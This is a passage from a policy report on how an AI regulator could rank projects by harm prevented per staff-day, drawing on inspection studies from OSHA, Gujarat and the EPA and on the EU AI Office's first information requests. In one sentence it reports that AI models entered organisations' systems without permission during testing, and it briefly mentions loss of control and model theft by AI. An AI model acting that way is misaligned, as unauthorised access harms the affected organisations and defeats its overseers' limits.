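Staff can make these estimates using the paths in the risk map. Suppose the illustrative unit puts the expected harm from unskilled people's attacks on hospitals at 90 points a year, where a point is an invented measure of harm. Staff believe that a thorough examination of developers' safeguards has an 80 per cent chance of getting them strengthened, and that stronger safeguards would halve the number of attackers who get useful help. If nothing else on the path changes, that would also halve the expected harm. The project therefore prevents an expected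 90 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36 points. It takes 600 staff-days, so it prevents 6 points for every 100 staff-days.

The estimate is too high if attackers can switch to another model. If a third of the attackers stopped by the safeguards succeed with a model downloaded from another company, the project prevents 24 points instead of 36, or 4 per 100 days. Staff also have to subtract any improvement that the developers would have made without the regulator. But a developer may strengthen its safeguards because it saw the regulator examine a competitor, and staff can reasonably count some of that improvement.

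*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* favours a similar approach for computer security. It describes a quantitative tool, still in development, based on attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into the steps it needs. Such methods require probabilities that an AI regulator often lacks. Even so, writing down the steps shows which missing number would change the answer most, which a coloured cell in a risk matrix cannot show.

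### Five projects and 2,000 days

The example unit has five projects to choose from. Together they need 3,000 staff-days, so the unit has to leave out at least 1,000 days of work. "Size of risk" means the expected harm if the unit does nothing. All the figures are illustrative.

| Project | Staff-days | Size of risk | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 40 | 5.0 |
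| B | 600 | 90 | 36 | 6.0 |
| C | 1,000 | 300 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 400 | 60 | 26 | 6.5 |
| E | 200 | 20 | 6 | 3.0 |

If the managers choose by size of risk, they pick C and then A. That leaves only 200 days, which go to E, and the unit prevents 91 points of harm. If they choose by return on staff time, they pick D, B and A. Too few days then remain for C, so the last 200 again go to E. This set prevents 108 points of harm, 19 per cent more with the same staff.

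Project C deals with the largest risk and would prevent more harm than any other single project. The regulator would still not choose it, because it takes half the budget and reduces its risk by only 15 per cent, whereas D reduces a much smaller risk by 43 per cent. The managers would need some courage to explain in public why they were leaving the largest risk on their map alone, because few people would consider the return on staff-days if a disaster followed.

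Suppose the unit raises its estimate of the harm prevented by C from 45 points to 48. The best set becomes B, C and D, which also takes exactly 2,000 days and prevents 110 points. A manager who worked down the ranking would miss this set, because C's return of 4.8 is still below A's 5.0. The ranking is a shortcut that can fail when projects are large and the unit cannot split them, so managers should compare whole sets of projects. Five projects make only 32 possible combinations, which a spreadsheet can check quickly.

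### How far to trust the estimates

Changing one estimate by three points moved 1,000 days of work, half the discretionary budget. This happened because the unit has two almost equally good ways to leave out 1,000 days. Dropping C gives up 45 points, and dropping A and E gives up 46. C therefore belongs in the best set once its estimate passes 46, and nobody can estimate the harm an AI regulator prevents to within one point in 45.

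The calculation is still useful because some of its results hold despite large errors in the estimates. B and D are in the best set whether C prevents 45 points or 48. Together they prevent an estimated 62, and the unit would do better without them only if the true total were below 45, more than a quarter lower. The managers can start B and D with some confidence. They should treat C and the pair A and E as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as which suits their staff or which they could stop early if it went badly.

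Scores tend to lose this information as they move up an organisation. Black and Baldwin (2010) observe in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that a number is often shorthand for a complicated judgement and can conceal the assessor's doubts. The UK's Financial Services Authority sorted risks into 15 categories, a scale so fine that it may suggest more precision than the underlying judgements had.

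The illustrative unit can ask for a low, a middle and a high estimate for each project, then check whether the best set of projects changes across that range. It could also copy Canada's banking regulator, whose supervisors have to state whether a risk is rising or falling and over what period. Black and Baldwin found this requirement to be a notable exception among regulators. It would suit AI well, because a risk with a middling score that comes from a rapidly improving model may need staff sooner than one with a higher score that has not changed for two years.

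### When to pay for information first

Staff who are unsure about a project can spend part of its budget finding out more. Suppose C is equally likely to prevent 25 or 65 points. The average is still 45, so a manager who had to decide today would leave C out and expect to prevent 108 points with the other four projects.

The unit could instead start B and D, which it wants in either case, and spend the first 100 of C's 1,000 days requesting developers' documents. If the answers show that C would prevent 65 points, the unit continues with C, and B, C and D together prevent 127. If they show that C would prevent only 25, the unit drops it and turns to A. A, B and D together prevent 102 points, and the remaining 100 days are too few for E. The two results average 114.5 points, so on these illustrative figures, making the requests first prevents 6.5 points more than deciding at once.

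The result depends on how uncertain the regulator is about C. If C would prevent either 40 points or 50, the same requests lead to 112 points or 102, an average of 107, which is worse than the 108 from deciding immediately. Information is worth the staff-days it takes only if it could change the choice and the change would matter enough. A regulator can easily forget this, because collecting more evidence nearly always feels responsible and nobody gets into trouble for it.

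It often makes sense for the AI Office to send an Article 91 request before testing, because the answers help staff decide which model to test. Requesting everything they might need can take more of their time, since they have to read what comes back. Before sending a request, staff should write down what they would do differently after each likely answer.

### Rare catastrophes and unknown probabilities

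In principle, expected harm can deal with a rare catastrophe by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous severity, but the probability is hard to find. Suppose the illustrative unit considers a sixth project, F, which would take 400 days and reduce the chance of a disaster worth 100,000 points by a quarter. If the chance is one in 1,000 a year, F prevents 25 points and is about as good as D. If it is one in 10,000, F prevents 2.5 points and is the worst project on the list. If it is one in 100, F prevents 250 points, more than the other five projects put together.

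There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which figure is right. Black and Baldwin note that regulators use the word "risk" for quite different situations. They may have plenty of incidents to calculate a probability from, only a few events, or an uncertainty to which no probability calculation applies. Inspectors of restaurant kitchens are usually in the first situation, while anyone assessing the loss of human control over an AI system is close to the last.

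The managers can still work out how likely the disaster must be for F to be worth doing. If F takes 400 days, the best use of the other 1,600 is A, B and E, which prevent 82 points. That is 26 fewer than the 108 the unit could prevent without F, so F is worth doing if the yearly chance of disaster is above about one in 960. Experts who would never agree on a figure may well agree on whether the chance is higher or lower than one in 1,000.

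Comparing two projects that aim to prevent the same catastrophe is easier still, because the unknown probability affects both equally. A 400-day project that cuts the chance by a quarter reduces the risk more per day of work than a 300-day project that cuts it by a tenth, however likely the catastrophe is. Staff can therefore rank these projects against each other even when they cannot compare them with ordinary work.

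Senior managers could set a fixed share of staff time for catastrophic risks, for example 400 of the illustrative unit's 2,000 days, and review it once a year. Without a fixed share, complaints and deadlines could use up the time, or somebody could keep justifying more of it by imagining a worse disaster. The share is a judgement about how much risk the public will accept. Black and Baldwin found that a regulator's tolerance of risk is often ultimately political, so ministers and legislators should hear about the choice before a disaster.

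When people disagree even about which outcomes are possible, a situation often called deep uncertainty, staff can look for measures that would help under many assumptions. One is better protection against model theft, because a fraudster, a hostile state or a terrorist could use a stolen model. Checks are also more useful before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model for download, than after it.

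### What to do with low-scoring risks

Ranking puts most risks at the bottom of the list, where they get no staff. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) studied these low-ranked risks with four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland. They point out that "low risk" in practice means low priority for the organisation, which is not the same as a small danger to the public. The regulators agreed that dry cleaners and septic tanks were low risks but disagreed about coal-fired power stations.

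A risk's rating also depends on the regulator's resources. A regulator may rate only as many risks "high" as it has the staff to deal with. Where companies with higher ratings pay higher fees, a regulator that needs income may rate them higher. If an AI regulator rates a risk as low because nobody is free to examine it, the entry should record that reason. Otherwise, a new employee may later take the rating as evidence of safety.

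Black and Baldwin sort the low risks further by asking whether a risk is low in itself or only because controls keep it low, and whether it could change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews it. The answers give four combinations, shown here with invented AI examples.

| | Unlikely to change before the next review | Likely to change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Low even without safeguards | A small model that drafts product descriptions. Act on complaints only. | Thousands of agents that all make the same small payment error. Count the errors across companies every year. |
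| Low only because safeguards work | A capable model that its developer rarely updates. Test the safeguards occasionally. | A capable model that its developer updates every month. Check the safeguards after each major update. |

A regulator can easily miss how small risks accumulate when it assesses one site or company at a time. In the 2012 article's example, a single farm that lets a little effluent into a river does almost no harm, but thousands of farms that clean their milking parlours in the same way can badly pollute it. Rating the cleaning practice across all the farms, instead of rating each farm separately, reveals the large combined risk.

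What counts as stable depends on how often the unit reviews its map. If it does so once a year and a developer replaces its model every three months, a rating that depends on safeguards will be out of date for most of the year. For frontier AI, few such ratings belong in the left-hand column of the table.

Scoring every low risk precisely would use up the time that giving it a low priority is meant to save. At an illustrative 10 days each, 40 low-scoring entries would take 400 days, as much as project D. The unit could instead sort them roughly and hold back a reserve of 200 days. On the figures above, the reserve replaces project E and lowers the harm prevented from 108 points to 102, a small loss. Half a post for following new developments, as suggested for the risk map, would take 75 of the reserve days. The other 125 would be enough for 12 checks of 10 days each.

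Staff should choose those entries at random. Suppose four of the 40 low-scoring entries are serious and a check always reveals this. Twelve random checks then have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. Managers would probably choose entries they already worry about, but the errors they are looking for are in the entries that nobody worries about. Random checks also make it harder for a company to rely on its low rating, and they produce evidence on whether the ratings predict anything. Researchers have examined that question in field studies of inspections.

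### Criteria that regulators publish

Regulators rarely publish a calculation like the one above, but some publish the questions they ask before taking on work. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. Under the 2023 version of its prioritisation principles, it considers a project's strategic significance, its likely impact, whether the CMA is best placed to act, whether it has the resources, and how risky the work is.

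Most of these criteria correspond to parts of the estimate of harm prevented per staff-day. Impact is the harm prevented, resources are the staff-days, and risk includes the chance that a case fails, which the 80 per cent figure in the hospital example accounted for. Asking who is best placed to act stops a regulator from taking credit for harm that another body would have prevented anyway. Strategic significance is harder to fit into the estimate. It can cover benefits that the estimate misses, such as a court ruling that settles the law for every developer, but it can also be used to justify a chief executive's favourite project.

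The CMA's principles apply to projects, whereas the risk-based systems that Black and Baldwin compared in 2010 mostly score companies and activities. The regulator states its objectives, decides how much risk it will tolerate, scores how likely and how harmful each problem would be, and assigns its inspectors according to the scores. The assessment combines the danger inherent in a company's business with the quality of its management and its record of compliance. Including management and compliance captures some of what a regulator can change, since a badly run company has more room to improve. But the score still mainly measures the size of the risk, and ranking by size was the rule that left the illustrative unit 17 points worse off.

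A small AI regulator could use both methods. Company scores suit routine supervision, because every developer gets some and the regulator only has to decide how much. For discretionary time, project criteria are a better fit, since most possible projects will get none. Publishing the criteria helps staff turn down a politician or company that complains loudly, because they can point to a rule that predates the complaint. The regulator would do better to keep the exact scores private, because a developer that knows it is near the bottom of the list has less reason to be careful.

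The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, the AI Office's informal talks with developers, as a "first tool of choice". The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, which summarises the Commission's answers to common questions, reports that the Office will use its formal powers if these talks are insufficient. This policy saves staff time when a company cooperates, but it gives little guidance on which risk or company to take up first.

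### The AI Office's first requests for information

The Office had to make that choice soon after its enforcement powers took effect. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about AI enforcement that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen published that weekend.

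One set of questions was about safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. The other was about copyright and training data and went to companies that had not published the required summaries.

Accounts differ on how many companies received each set. Mondaq puts the training-data group alone at more than 30. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) cites a Commission statement that more than 30 companies received requests in total across the two subjects. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reported that Virkkunen spoke in October of about 10 companies for the safety questions and about 20 for the training-data questions. Those numbers fit the Commission's total, so "more than 30" most likely covers both groups.

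The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that some leading developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Close contact did not guarantee an exemption, since OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests and a Commission spokesman said on 1 September that it was in close contact with both.

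In its safety questions, the Office asked how developers protect their models and buildings, and in particular how they would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, whether developers act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. According to TVN24, the Office sent the requests with guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

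This was a sensible way to begin, judged by harm prevented per staff-day. Protection against theft matters for nearly every kind of misuse, so the Office could ask about it without first settling whether cyberattacks or biological weapons were the greater danger. Answers to the questions about outside evaluators may spare the Office some testing by showing what others have already done. The training-data questions address a less dangerous problem, but they take little staff time because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

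Reading the answers takes more staff time than sending the requests. If the illustrative unit sent the same requests and spent 15 days on each of 10 safety answers and 3 days on each of 20 training-data answers, it would need 210 days, a little over a tenth of its discretionary time. Only 60 of those days would go to the training-data answers. The balance would change if many companies gave evasive answers and staff had to write to them again.

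The choice also followed a summer of alarming news, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure in late July that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during testing. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported on 31 July that observers expected the Office to begin with widespread problems such as safety and security. The Hugging Face incident was already public by then, so one cannot tell from the timing whether the Office was following its own assessment or the news.

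### A few developers or the full range of risks

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Touzet pointed to the Office's small enforcement staff and told Soares that the first three to six months are likely to set the tone for years. Touzet suggested cyber risks as one possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had yet drawn attention to them.

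SaferAI was among the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes a similar letter that asks for full use of the powers over models with systemic risk. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed the second letter.

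Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, urged the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. In comments to Dagens PS, Lazaro Cabrera said it should consider the full range of risks instead of setting priorities based on headlines.

Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because Touzet is mainly discussing which companies to supervise and Lazaro Cabrera which harms to look for. The Office could spend most of its time on 10 developers and still check their models for manipulation and discrimination as well as for help with cyberattacks. Both also reject waiting for an incident before taking a risk seriously.

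SaferAI's and the CDT's approaches still conflict over harms that do not need the most capable models. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon gains a good deal from a better model, so supervising the leading developers covers much of that risk. A company that screens job applicants unfairly can do so with an old or cheap model from a small provider, which SaferAI's approach would leave largely alone. The case for SaferAI's approach is that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only the most capable models, and national authorities are responsible for most systems used in recruitment. The case for the CDT's approach is stronger for the chatbots and platforms that the Digital Omnibus put under the AI Office, because no national authority will supervise them instead.

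Concentrating staff time on one developer also brings diminishing returns. Suppose each test takes 300 days, and a first test of a leading developer's model would prevent 30 points of harm, a second 15 and a third 8, because the first test finds the worst weaknesses. A first test at a smaller developer would prevent 12. With 900 days, three tests at the leading developer would prevent 53 points of harm, while two there and one at the smaller developer would prevent 57. On these figures, SaferAI is right that the first days should go to the leading developer, but the third test should go to the smaller one.

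Some headlines are evidence of risk, which makes them harder to handle than either position suggests. Touzet described the Hugging Face break-in to The Next Web as a warning shot on two of the Code's four risks. A regulator that ignored the break-in to look independent would also be making a mistake.

Virkkunen ranks cybersecurity first among present risks and sees biological weapons as a possible future danger, according to Rhein-Zeitung. That ranking is reasonable given the incidents so far, but it is a weak basis for dividing staff time. Safeguards against biological misuse have to work before a model can give a terrorist serious help, and staff may need months to examine them.

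Before managers move staff because of an incident, the illustrative unit could require someone to name the entry in the risk map that the incident affects and write down the old estimate, the new one and the reason for the change. If nobody can name an estimate that has changed, the staff would stay on their current work. After the Hugging Face break-in, staff would have raised their estimate of the probability that an attack gets past a real organisation's defences, and cyber projects would have moved up the list.

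## Whether targeted inspection reduces harm

The ranking of the illustrative unit's projects assumes that a regulator's work makes companies safer and that its staff can tell where that work will help. Nobody has tested these assumptions on AI developers. Economists have tested them on older regulators, which oversee thousands of similar sites and can count injuries or measure pollution.

### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

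The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the roughly 8 million workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA used injury rates to choose some of the workplaces it inspected. Each year it listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates in its survey of hazardous industries, and about 7,000 with the next highest. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on a list, so OSHA's software picked some at random.

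Johnson, Levine and Toffel used this lottery in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) to compare workplaces that the software had picked with equally dangerous ones that it had not. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, and some workplaces were listed in more than one year. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate that an inspection was worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times what it cost OSHA.

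The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Being picked for inspection lowered injuries by only about 3.5 per cent, partly because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the workplaces picked and later inspected more than a quarter of those not picked. The 9 per cent is an estimate for workplaces that OSHA inspected. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, called an earlier version of the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, because the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. An older study of random inspections in California gives some support, as it found a 9.4 per cent fall in injury rates (cited in Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*).

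Johnson and colleagues also calculated what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections and a different way of choosing workplaces.

| Which workplaces OSHA inspects first | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years earlier (the actual rule) | 1.0 |
| Worst injury record over four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.1 |
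| Largest reduction in injuries predicted by a machine-learning model | 2.2 |

Most of the gain from better targeting comes from using more years of records, which does not require machine learning. Conversable Economist explains that a single bad accident can put a fairly safe workplace on an inspection list based on one year of records, although inspecting it will achieve little.

The last two rows are close, so ranking workplaces by the size of the problem worked almost as well as ranking them by what an inspection would prevent. This shortcut works when visits are similar, but not for the illustrative AI unit's five projects, which differ much more in cost and effect.

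OSHA never used the alternative lists, so these gains are estimates. Johnson and colleagues trained models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and estimated similar benefits when they applied the models to later years, which suggests that OSHA could have used them at the time.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on the effect of more inspection without better targeting. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

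The plants that received the extra visits complied only slightly better than the others. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator chose itself. Random visits also rarely led to a penalty, probably because officials tended to act only on serious violations. A supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* shows that officials took no further action in about 83 per cent of the decisions studied, and were more likely to act when pollution was far above the limit. These officials did not know which plants were in the group given extra inspections, so they could not have deliberately treated those plants more leniently.

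Duflo and colleagues modelled the regulator and the plants to separate the effect of choosing which plants to visit from the effect of the visits themselves. When the regulator was free to choose, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. In the model, the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though it had poor information about pollution.

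The threefold figure is weaker evidence than the small change in compliance, because it depends on assumptions about how plants respond to inspections and penalties. About 18 per cent of the plants did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but the losses were similar in both groups, so they probably did not distort the comparison.

### Why choosing well can matter more than inspecting more

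Targeting helps because a few sites often cause much of the harm. Suppose 100 plants cause 100 points of harm a year, the worst 10 cause 60 of those points, and an inspection halves the harm at any plant. Ten random inspections would prevent 5 points on average, and 20 would prevent 10. Inspecting the worst 10 plants would prevent 30. If inspectors mistakenly chose five ordinary plants along with five of the worst, they would still prevent about 16 points, more than with 20 random inspections. If every plant caused the same harm, targeting would make no difference.

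The potential gains from targeting can look very large when a regulator visits few of its many sites. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10 per cent in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection, based on features such as location and industry. It estimated that inspecting the facilities with the highest predicted risk could find more than seven times as many violations.

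SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, from a Stanford research institute, says that the same method could double the number of violations found. This lower figure is the safer guide to what a regulator could achieve, because it probably allows for practical limits, such as separate state budgets and the need to keep some chance of inspection for every facility. Both figures come from calculations with past data, and both count violations, which can range from a missing form to a poisoned river, instead of measuring pollution.

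Counting violations can lead inspectors to pursue those that are easiest to prove instead of those that do the most harm. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax agency audits many low-income people because computers can easily show that their claims are wrong, although auditing a few very rich people might recover more money. An AI regulator that counted breaches would have a similar reason to pursue missing summaries of training data before weak safeguards against biological weapons, because weak safeguards are much harder to prove.

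### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

A regulator also has to decide how to treat a company after finding a violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes air polluters with severe or repeated violations as "high priority violators", who face more inspections and higher fines. A Texas oil refinery was put in this class in 2011, after a valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. Its fine for a smaller release in 2012 was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control and monitoring, and returned to normal supervision in 2013.

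Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much the EPA reduces pollution damage by penalising plants more heavily when they have a history of violations. They used more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what inspections, fines and new equipment cost each plant, then simulated how plants would behave if penalties did not depend on their history. Pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its actual level, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519 per cent.

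For example, suppose a company has just committed a breach and expects three more unless it fixes the cause, which would cost €10 million. With a flat fine of €3 million, the three future breaches would cost €9 million, so the company pays the fines and doesn't fix the cause. With a fine of €1 million for the first breach and €4 million for each repeat, the future breaches would cost €12 million, so the company fixes the cause. It then pays only €1 million in fines, compared with €12 million for all four breaches under the flat fine.

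The percentages come from a simulation, not an experiment, so they are less reliable than the mechanism. In a 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues had put the increase in damage at 267 per cent. They also found in that draft that raising fines even more steeply for high-priority violators would change little. A regulator may therefore get most of the benefit from a clear difference between the penalties for first and repeat offences, without many levels of penalty.

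### How targeting can mislead a regulator

If companies know that OSHA inspects workplaces above a certain injury rate, they may leave injuries off the record to stay below it. Johnson and colleagues looked for a cluster of workplaces just below OSHA's cutoffs and found none. They also found that a higher risk of inspection did not by itself make workplaces safer. Workplaces just above a cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but those that were not inspected had as many injuries afterwards as workplaces just below it.

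Both results probably reflect how little companies knew about their chance of being inspected. OSHA changed the cutoffs in most years, used injury rates from two years earlier, and told companies they were on the list only when an inspector arrived. An AI regulator that deals with the same 12 developers every month cannot keep its inspection patterns secret as easily. It should publish the penalties for repeat breaches, because they deter only companies that expect them, but keep what it inspects unpredictable.

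Past inspections also distort the data that regulators use to choose new ones. Suppose inspectors find a violation in 20 per cent of visits to each of two industries, but make 90 visits to one and 10 to the other. They find 18 violations in the first and 2 in the second. An official who looks only at the totals will think the first industry is nine times worse and may send even more inspectors there. Those inspectors would find more violations, which would seem to confirm the official's mistake.

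An unsafe company can look safe if nobody inspects it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules, and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose dangerous conditions have not yet caused serious harm. To avoid missing such firms, OSHA added to its inspection lists some workplaces that had not answered its injury survey or had reported very few injuries. Likewise, an AI developer that reports no incidents may have good safeguards or poor monitoring, and a regulator cannot tell which from the developer's reports alone.

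### What random checks add

Random checks correct these errors because the regulator's earlier beliefs do not influence which companies it checks. In the two-industry example, 50 random visits to each industry would find about 10 violations in each, and the apparent difference would disappear. Random checks also give every company some chance of an inspection, however well it understands the rule.

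A large agency can learn a lot by choosing a small share of its audits at random. The US tax agency runs random audits alongside the ones it chooses by risk. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to train models that predict tax evasion, because random audits avoid the bias in risk-based selection. That is about 14,000 random audits a year, compared with nearly 792,000 risk-based audits in 2014.

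*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) notes the criticism that random tax audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas where the agency already knows of evasion. The Gujarat estimate gives a rough idea of how much less harm a regulator prevents when it makes some inspections random. If a chosen inspection prevents 3 points of harm and a random one prevents 1, 100 chosen inspections prevent 300 points. Replacing 10 of them with random ones lowers the total to 280, a loss of just under 7 per cent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because managers would give up the least promising of the chosen inspections.

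### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

Statistical targeting of the kind that Johnson or Hino and their colleagues studied will not work for frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them. Even with 16,141 entries, the OSHA study could only just detect a 3.5 per cent fall in injuries. If accidents at AI developers varied as much as injuries at those workplaces, a study of 12 developers would have a margin of error about 37 times as wide. Inspections would have to reduce accidents by roughly 70 per cent for such a study to distinguish the effect from chance.

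Predicting which developer will have an accident is no easier. The OSHA models used more than two dozen kinds of information, from working hours to past penalties. A predictive model that uses more kinds of information than there are companies to learn from can fit past accidents perfectly and still fail to predict new ones. Counting each AI model separately gives a larger sample, but models from the same developer share staff, training methods and safeguards, so each extra one adds little information. The accidents that matter most may also be unlike any in the data.

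Old records are also less useful when products change quickly. A warehouse's injury rate from two years ago usually reflects much the same building and work as today, but an AI developer's record from then covers models it may no longer sell. The OSHA lesson about using four years of records therefore applies only to things that change slowly, such as whether a developer answers requests honestly and keeps its promises.

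Escalation should carry over better, because it depends on what each company expects rather than on a large sample. If a developer gave an incomplete answer, the illustrative unit could set a shorter deadline and check the developer's other claims more closely, and then have its model independently tested. As with the Texas refinery, the developer would return to normal supervision once it had fixed every outstanding problem. Large developers deal with the regulator repeatedly, so they have reason to care about their status. Fines must still be large enough for a very rich company to notice.

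Leniency towards first offences would be dangerous where a single failure could kill many people. The EPA's system accounts for this risk by giving some violations high priority status at once. An AI regulator could likewise decide in advance that certain failures, such as leaving a dangerous model open to theft, will lead directly to its strongest measures.

The Gujarat study also supports giving experienced staff some freedom to choose whom to inspect. Someone who meets a developer every month may notice evasive answers, a rushed release or the departure of a safety team long before they appear in a database. But Gujarat's officials knew industrial plants from years of inspections, and staff at a new AI regulator may have much less experience. The unit could ask staff to write down why they chose each target and what they expect to find. Managers could then learn whose hunches tend to be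 right, although with so few cases this may take years.

Random checks remain useful if the unit uses them to choose which parts of each developer's work to check, rather than which developers to inspect. Routine supervision already covers all 12 developers, but staff cannot verify everything a developer tells them. Suppose a safety report makes 50 claims that staff could check, such as how often a model refused dangerous requests, and 10 of them are wrong. Five random checks have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and 10 checks have a 92 per cent chance. If each check took two staff-days, five would take 10 of the 150 staff-days that the unit spends on each developer. The developer should not know which claims staff will check until it has submitted the report.

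The unit should also vary which models and safeguards it examines, including some it considers safe. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) found in simulations that an audit sample can be biased when selection depends on what the auditors want to measure, and that adding cases to make the sample more representative reduces the bias. If AI testers examine only models with known weaknesses, they cannot learn how often other models fail.

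Statistical prediction may still help to target inspections of the more ordinary AI products that the AI Office, under the Digital Omnibus, and national authorities supervise. Chatbots and image generators may be numerous enough, and their labelling failures common enough, for a model to learn from. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab is helping the EPA to extend a model for targeting hazardous-waste inspections to cover air and water pollution. An AI regulator would first need to check a few hundred of these AI products at random, because otherwise its model would learn mainly from products that users had complained about.

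## Specialist divisions and cross-disciplinary units compared

How a regulator groups its staff affects how long a case takes and who notices its problems. In an invented case, a developer plans to release a new model in eight weeks and sends the 36-person unit a 200-page safety report. The developer reports in the chapter on cyberattacks that the model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises, and that the company would have added stronger safeguards if the model had solved 20. According to a footnote, the model had only one attempt at each exercise.

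A cyber tester would doubt that score, because a real attacker can keep trying. If the model solves an exercise on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving the exercise at least once in ten attempts. With repeated attempts, the score could easily pass 20. Someone who has never run such a test would probably pass over the footnote.

### The case in specialist divisions

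In a regulator with specialist divisions, a case officer in the supervision division reads the report first, checks that no chapter is missing and sends the cyber chapter to the testing division. The chapter waits there until a tester is free. The tester notices the footnote and writes to tell the legal division that the score is probably too low.

After another wait, a lawyer picks up the note and has to decide whether the developer has broken the AI Act. "Probably too low" could mean a true score of 14 or 30. The lawyer asks the testers which it is, and the question goes to the back of their queue. After they answer, the lawyer drafts an Article 91 request for the developer's reports on its cyber tests. The tester wanted the log of every attempt, but nobody showed the tester the draft, so the request omits the log. The three divisions have different heads, so the decision to send the request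 goes up to the director, who has read a one-page summary.

*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in regulatory sandboxes for AI. Developers and regulators each know their own field but lack the other's vocabulary. Test results also mean little without context. For example, 99 per cent accuracy may be enough for a security camera that raises alerts, but not for a car that has to detect pedestrians. Landa-Oregi and colleagues base this on their own work assessing AI systems for companies, and have not measured how often such misunderstandings change a decision.

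Specialist divisions also have an advantage in this case, because the cyber testers work together. One of them may remember that a rival developer gave its model ten attempts at each exercise, which would give the regulator a standard to hold the company to.

### The case in a cross-disciplinary unit

In a regulator with cross-disciplinary units, a case officer, a tester and a lawyer might deal with this developer all year under one manager. All three read the report in the same week. When the tester says the score is too low, the lawyer asks by how much and gets an immediate answer. The tester reads the draft request and adds the logs. The manager has heard the whole discussion and can decide the same day.

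However, the unit has only one cyber tester. If that person is ill or busy, the chapter is delayed, even if the next unit's tester has nothing urgent to do. Nobody else in the unit can check the tester's judgement either. The next unit's tester may accept single attempts from another developer, and the two companies then face different standards that nobody chose.

### Gulick's four ways to group staff, and Simon's reply

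In 1937, Luther Gulick, an American scholar of public administration, wrote that an organisation can group its staff by purpose, process, clientele or place. An AI regulator could have a unit for cyber risk (purpose), a division for model testing (process), a unit for each large developer (clientele) or an office in each country (place). Gulick thought that each employee should have only one boss, a principle called unity of command, because having several causes confusion.

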